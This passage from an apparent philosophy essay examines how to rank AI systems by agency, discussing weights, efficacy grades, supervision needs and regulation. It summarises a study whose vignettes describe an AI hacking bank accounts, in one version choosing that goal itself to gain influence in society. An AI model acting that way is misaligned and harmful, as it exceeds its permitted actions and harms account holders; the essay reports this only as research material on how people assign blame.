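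Weights are harder to choose when the purpose is to judge moral status. Some people may think that a being matters because it can reflect on its own reasons, and others because it has plans that somebody could frustrate. We couldn't use a record of past events to determine which weights are right, because the dispute is about what matters. Naming a purpose narrows the choice of weights only as far as people agree on what the purpose requires.

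We can also use a purpose to decide how fine the levels need to be. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people assign responsibility when an AI system hacks bank accounts. They gave three groups of about 50 people different versions of a story. With low AI agency, a person told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. With medium agency, the person only asked it to make money, and it chose to hack. With high agency, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted more influence in society. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and the person had caused the losses, and how much each was to blame.

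| AI agency | AI as cause | Person as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Raising the AI's agency from low to medium moved most of the responsibility from the person to the AI. Raising it from medium to high made no significant difference to who people thought had caused the losses, even though an AI that chooses its own goals is much more autonomous. A scale designed to predict such judgements might therefore need only two levels of autonomy. With groups of this size and a single story, the study could have missed a small effect. Courts may also have good reasons to draw a line that ordinary people don't.

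### Would it still be a ranking of agency?

A ranking that serves a purpose well may no longer rank systems by agency. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing in different versions of the story, so their judgements depended partly on who was human. A ranking that matched those judgements would separate a person from an AI system with an identical profile.

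The matrix for efficacy raises a similar problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade environments partly by how much they matter to human life and well-being. If a program has complete control of a simulated power grid and engineers then connect it to a real one, its efficacy grade rises from 3 to 5. The higher grade is right for judging how dangerous the program is, but part of the increase reflects what people stand to lose, since the program pursues the same goal in the same way as before.

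Weights chosen to predict the need for supervision could conflict with dominance. Suppose that systems which reflect on their reasons make fewer dangerous mistakes. The best prediction would then give reflection a negative weight, because more of it means less supervision is needed. A system could score higher than another on every dimension and still rank below it. Hardly anyone would say that this system had less agency, so the ranking would be wrong about agency even though it predicted the need for supervision accurately.

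A defender could answer that purposes often give a general word a more specific sense. A coach who ranks athletes by fitness for a marathon is still ranking them by fitness, though a weightlifting coach would rank them differently. The comparison is fair as long as every dimension the ranking uses counts in favour of more agency and nothing except agency affects the result. A ranking by autonomy and efficacy can meet both conditions if efficacy leaves out the value of what is at stake. It then compares systems on the aspects of agency that matter for supervision.

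People who write rules often don't need to compare systems' overall agency. A rule could cover every system that can spend money and acts for more than an hour without approval, rather than every system with at least as much agency as a scrub jay. An inspector could check both conditions without comparing the system's ability to plan with a jay's.
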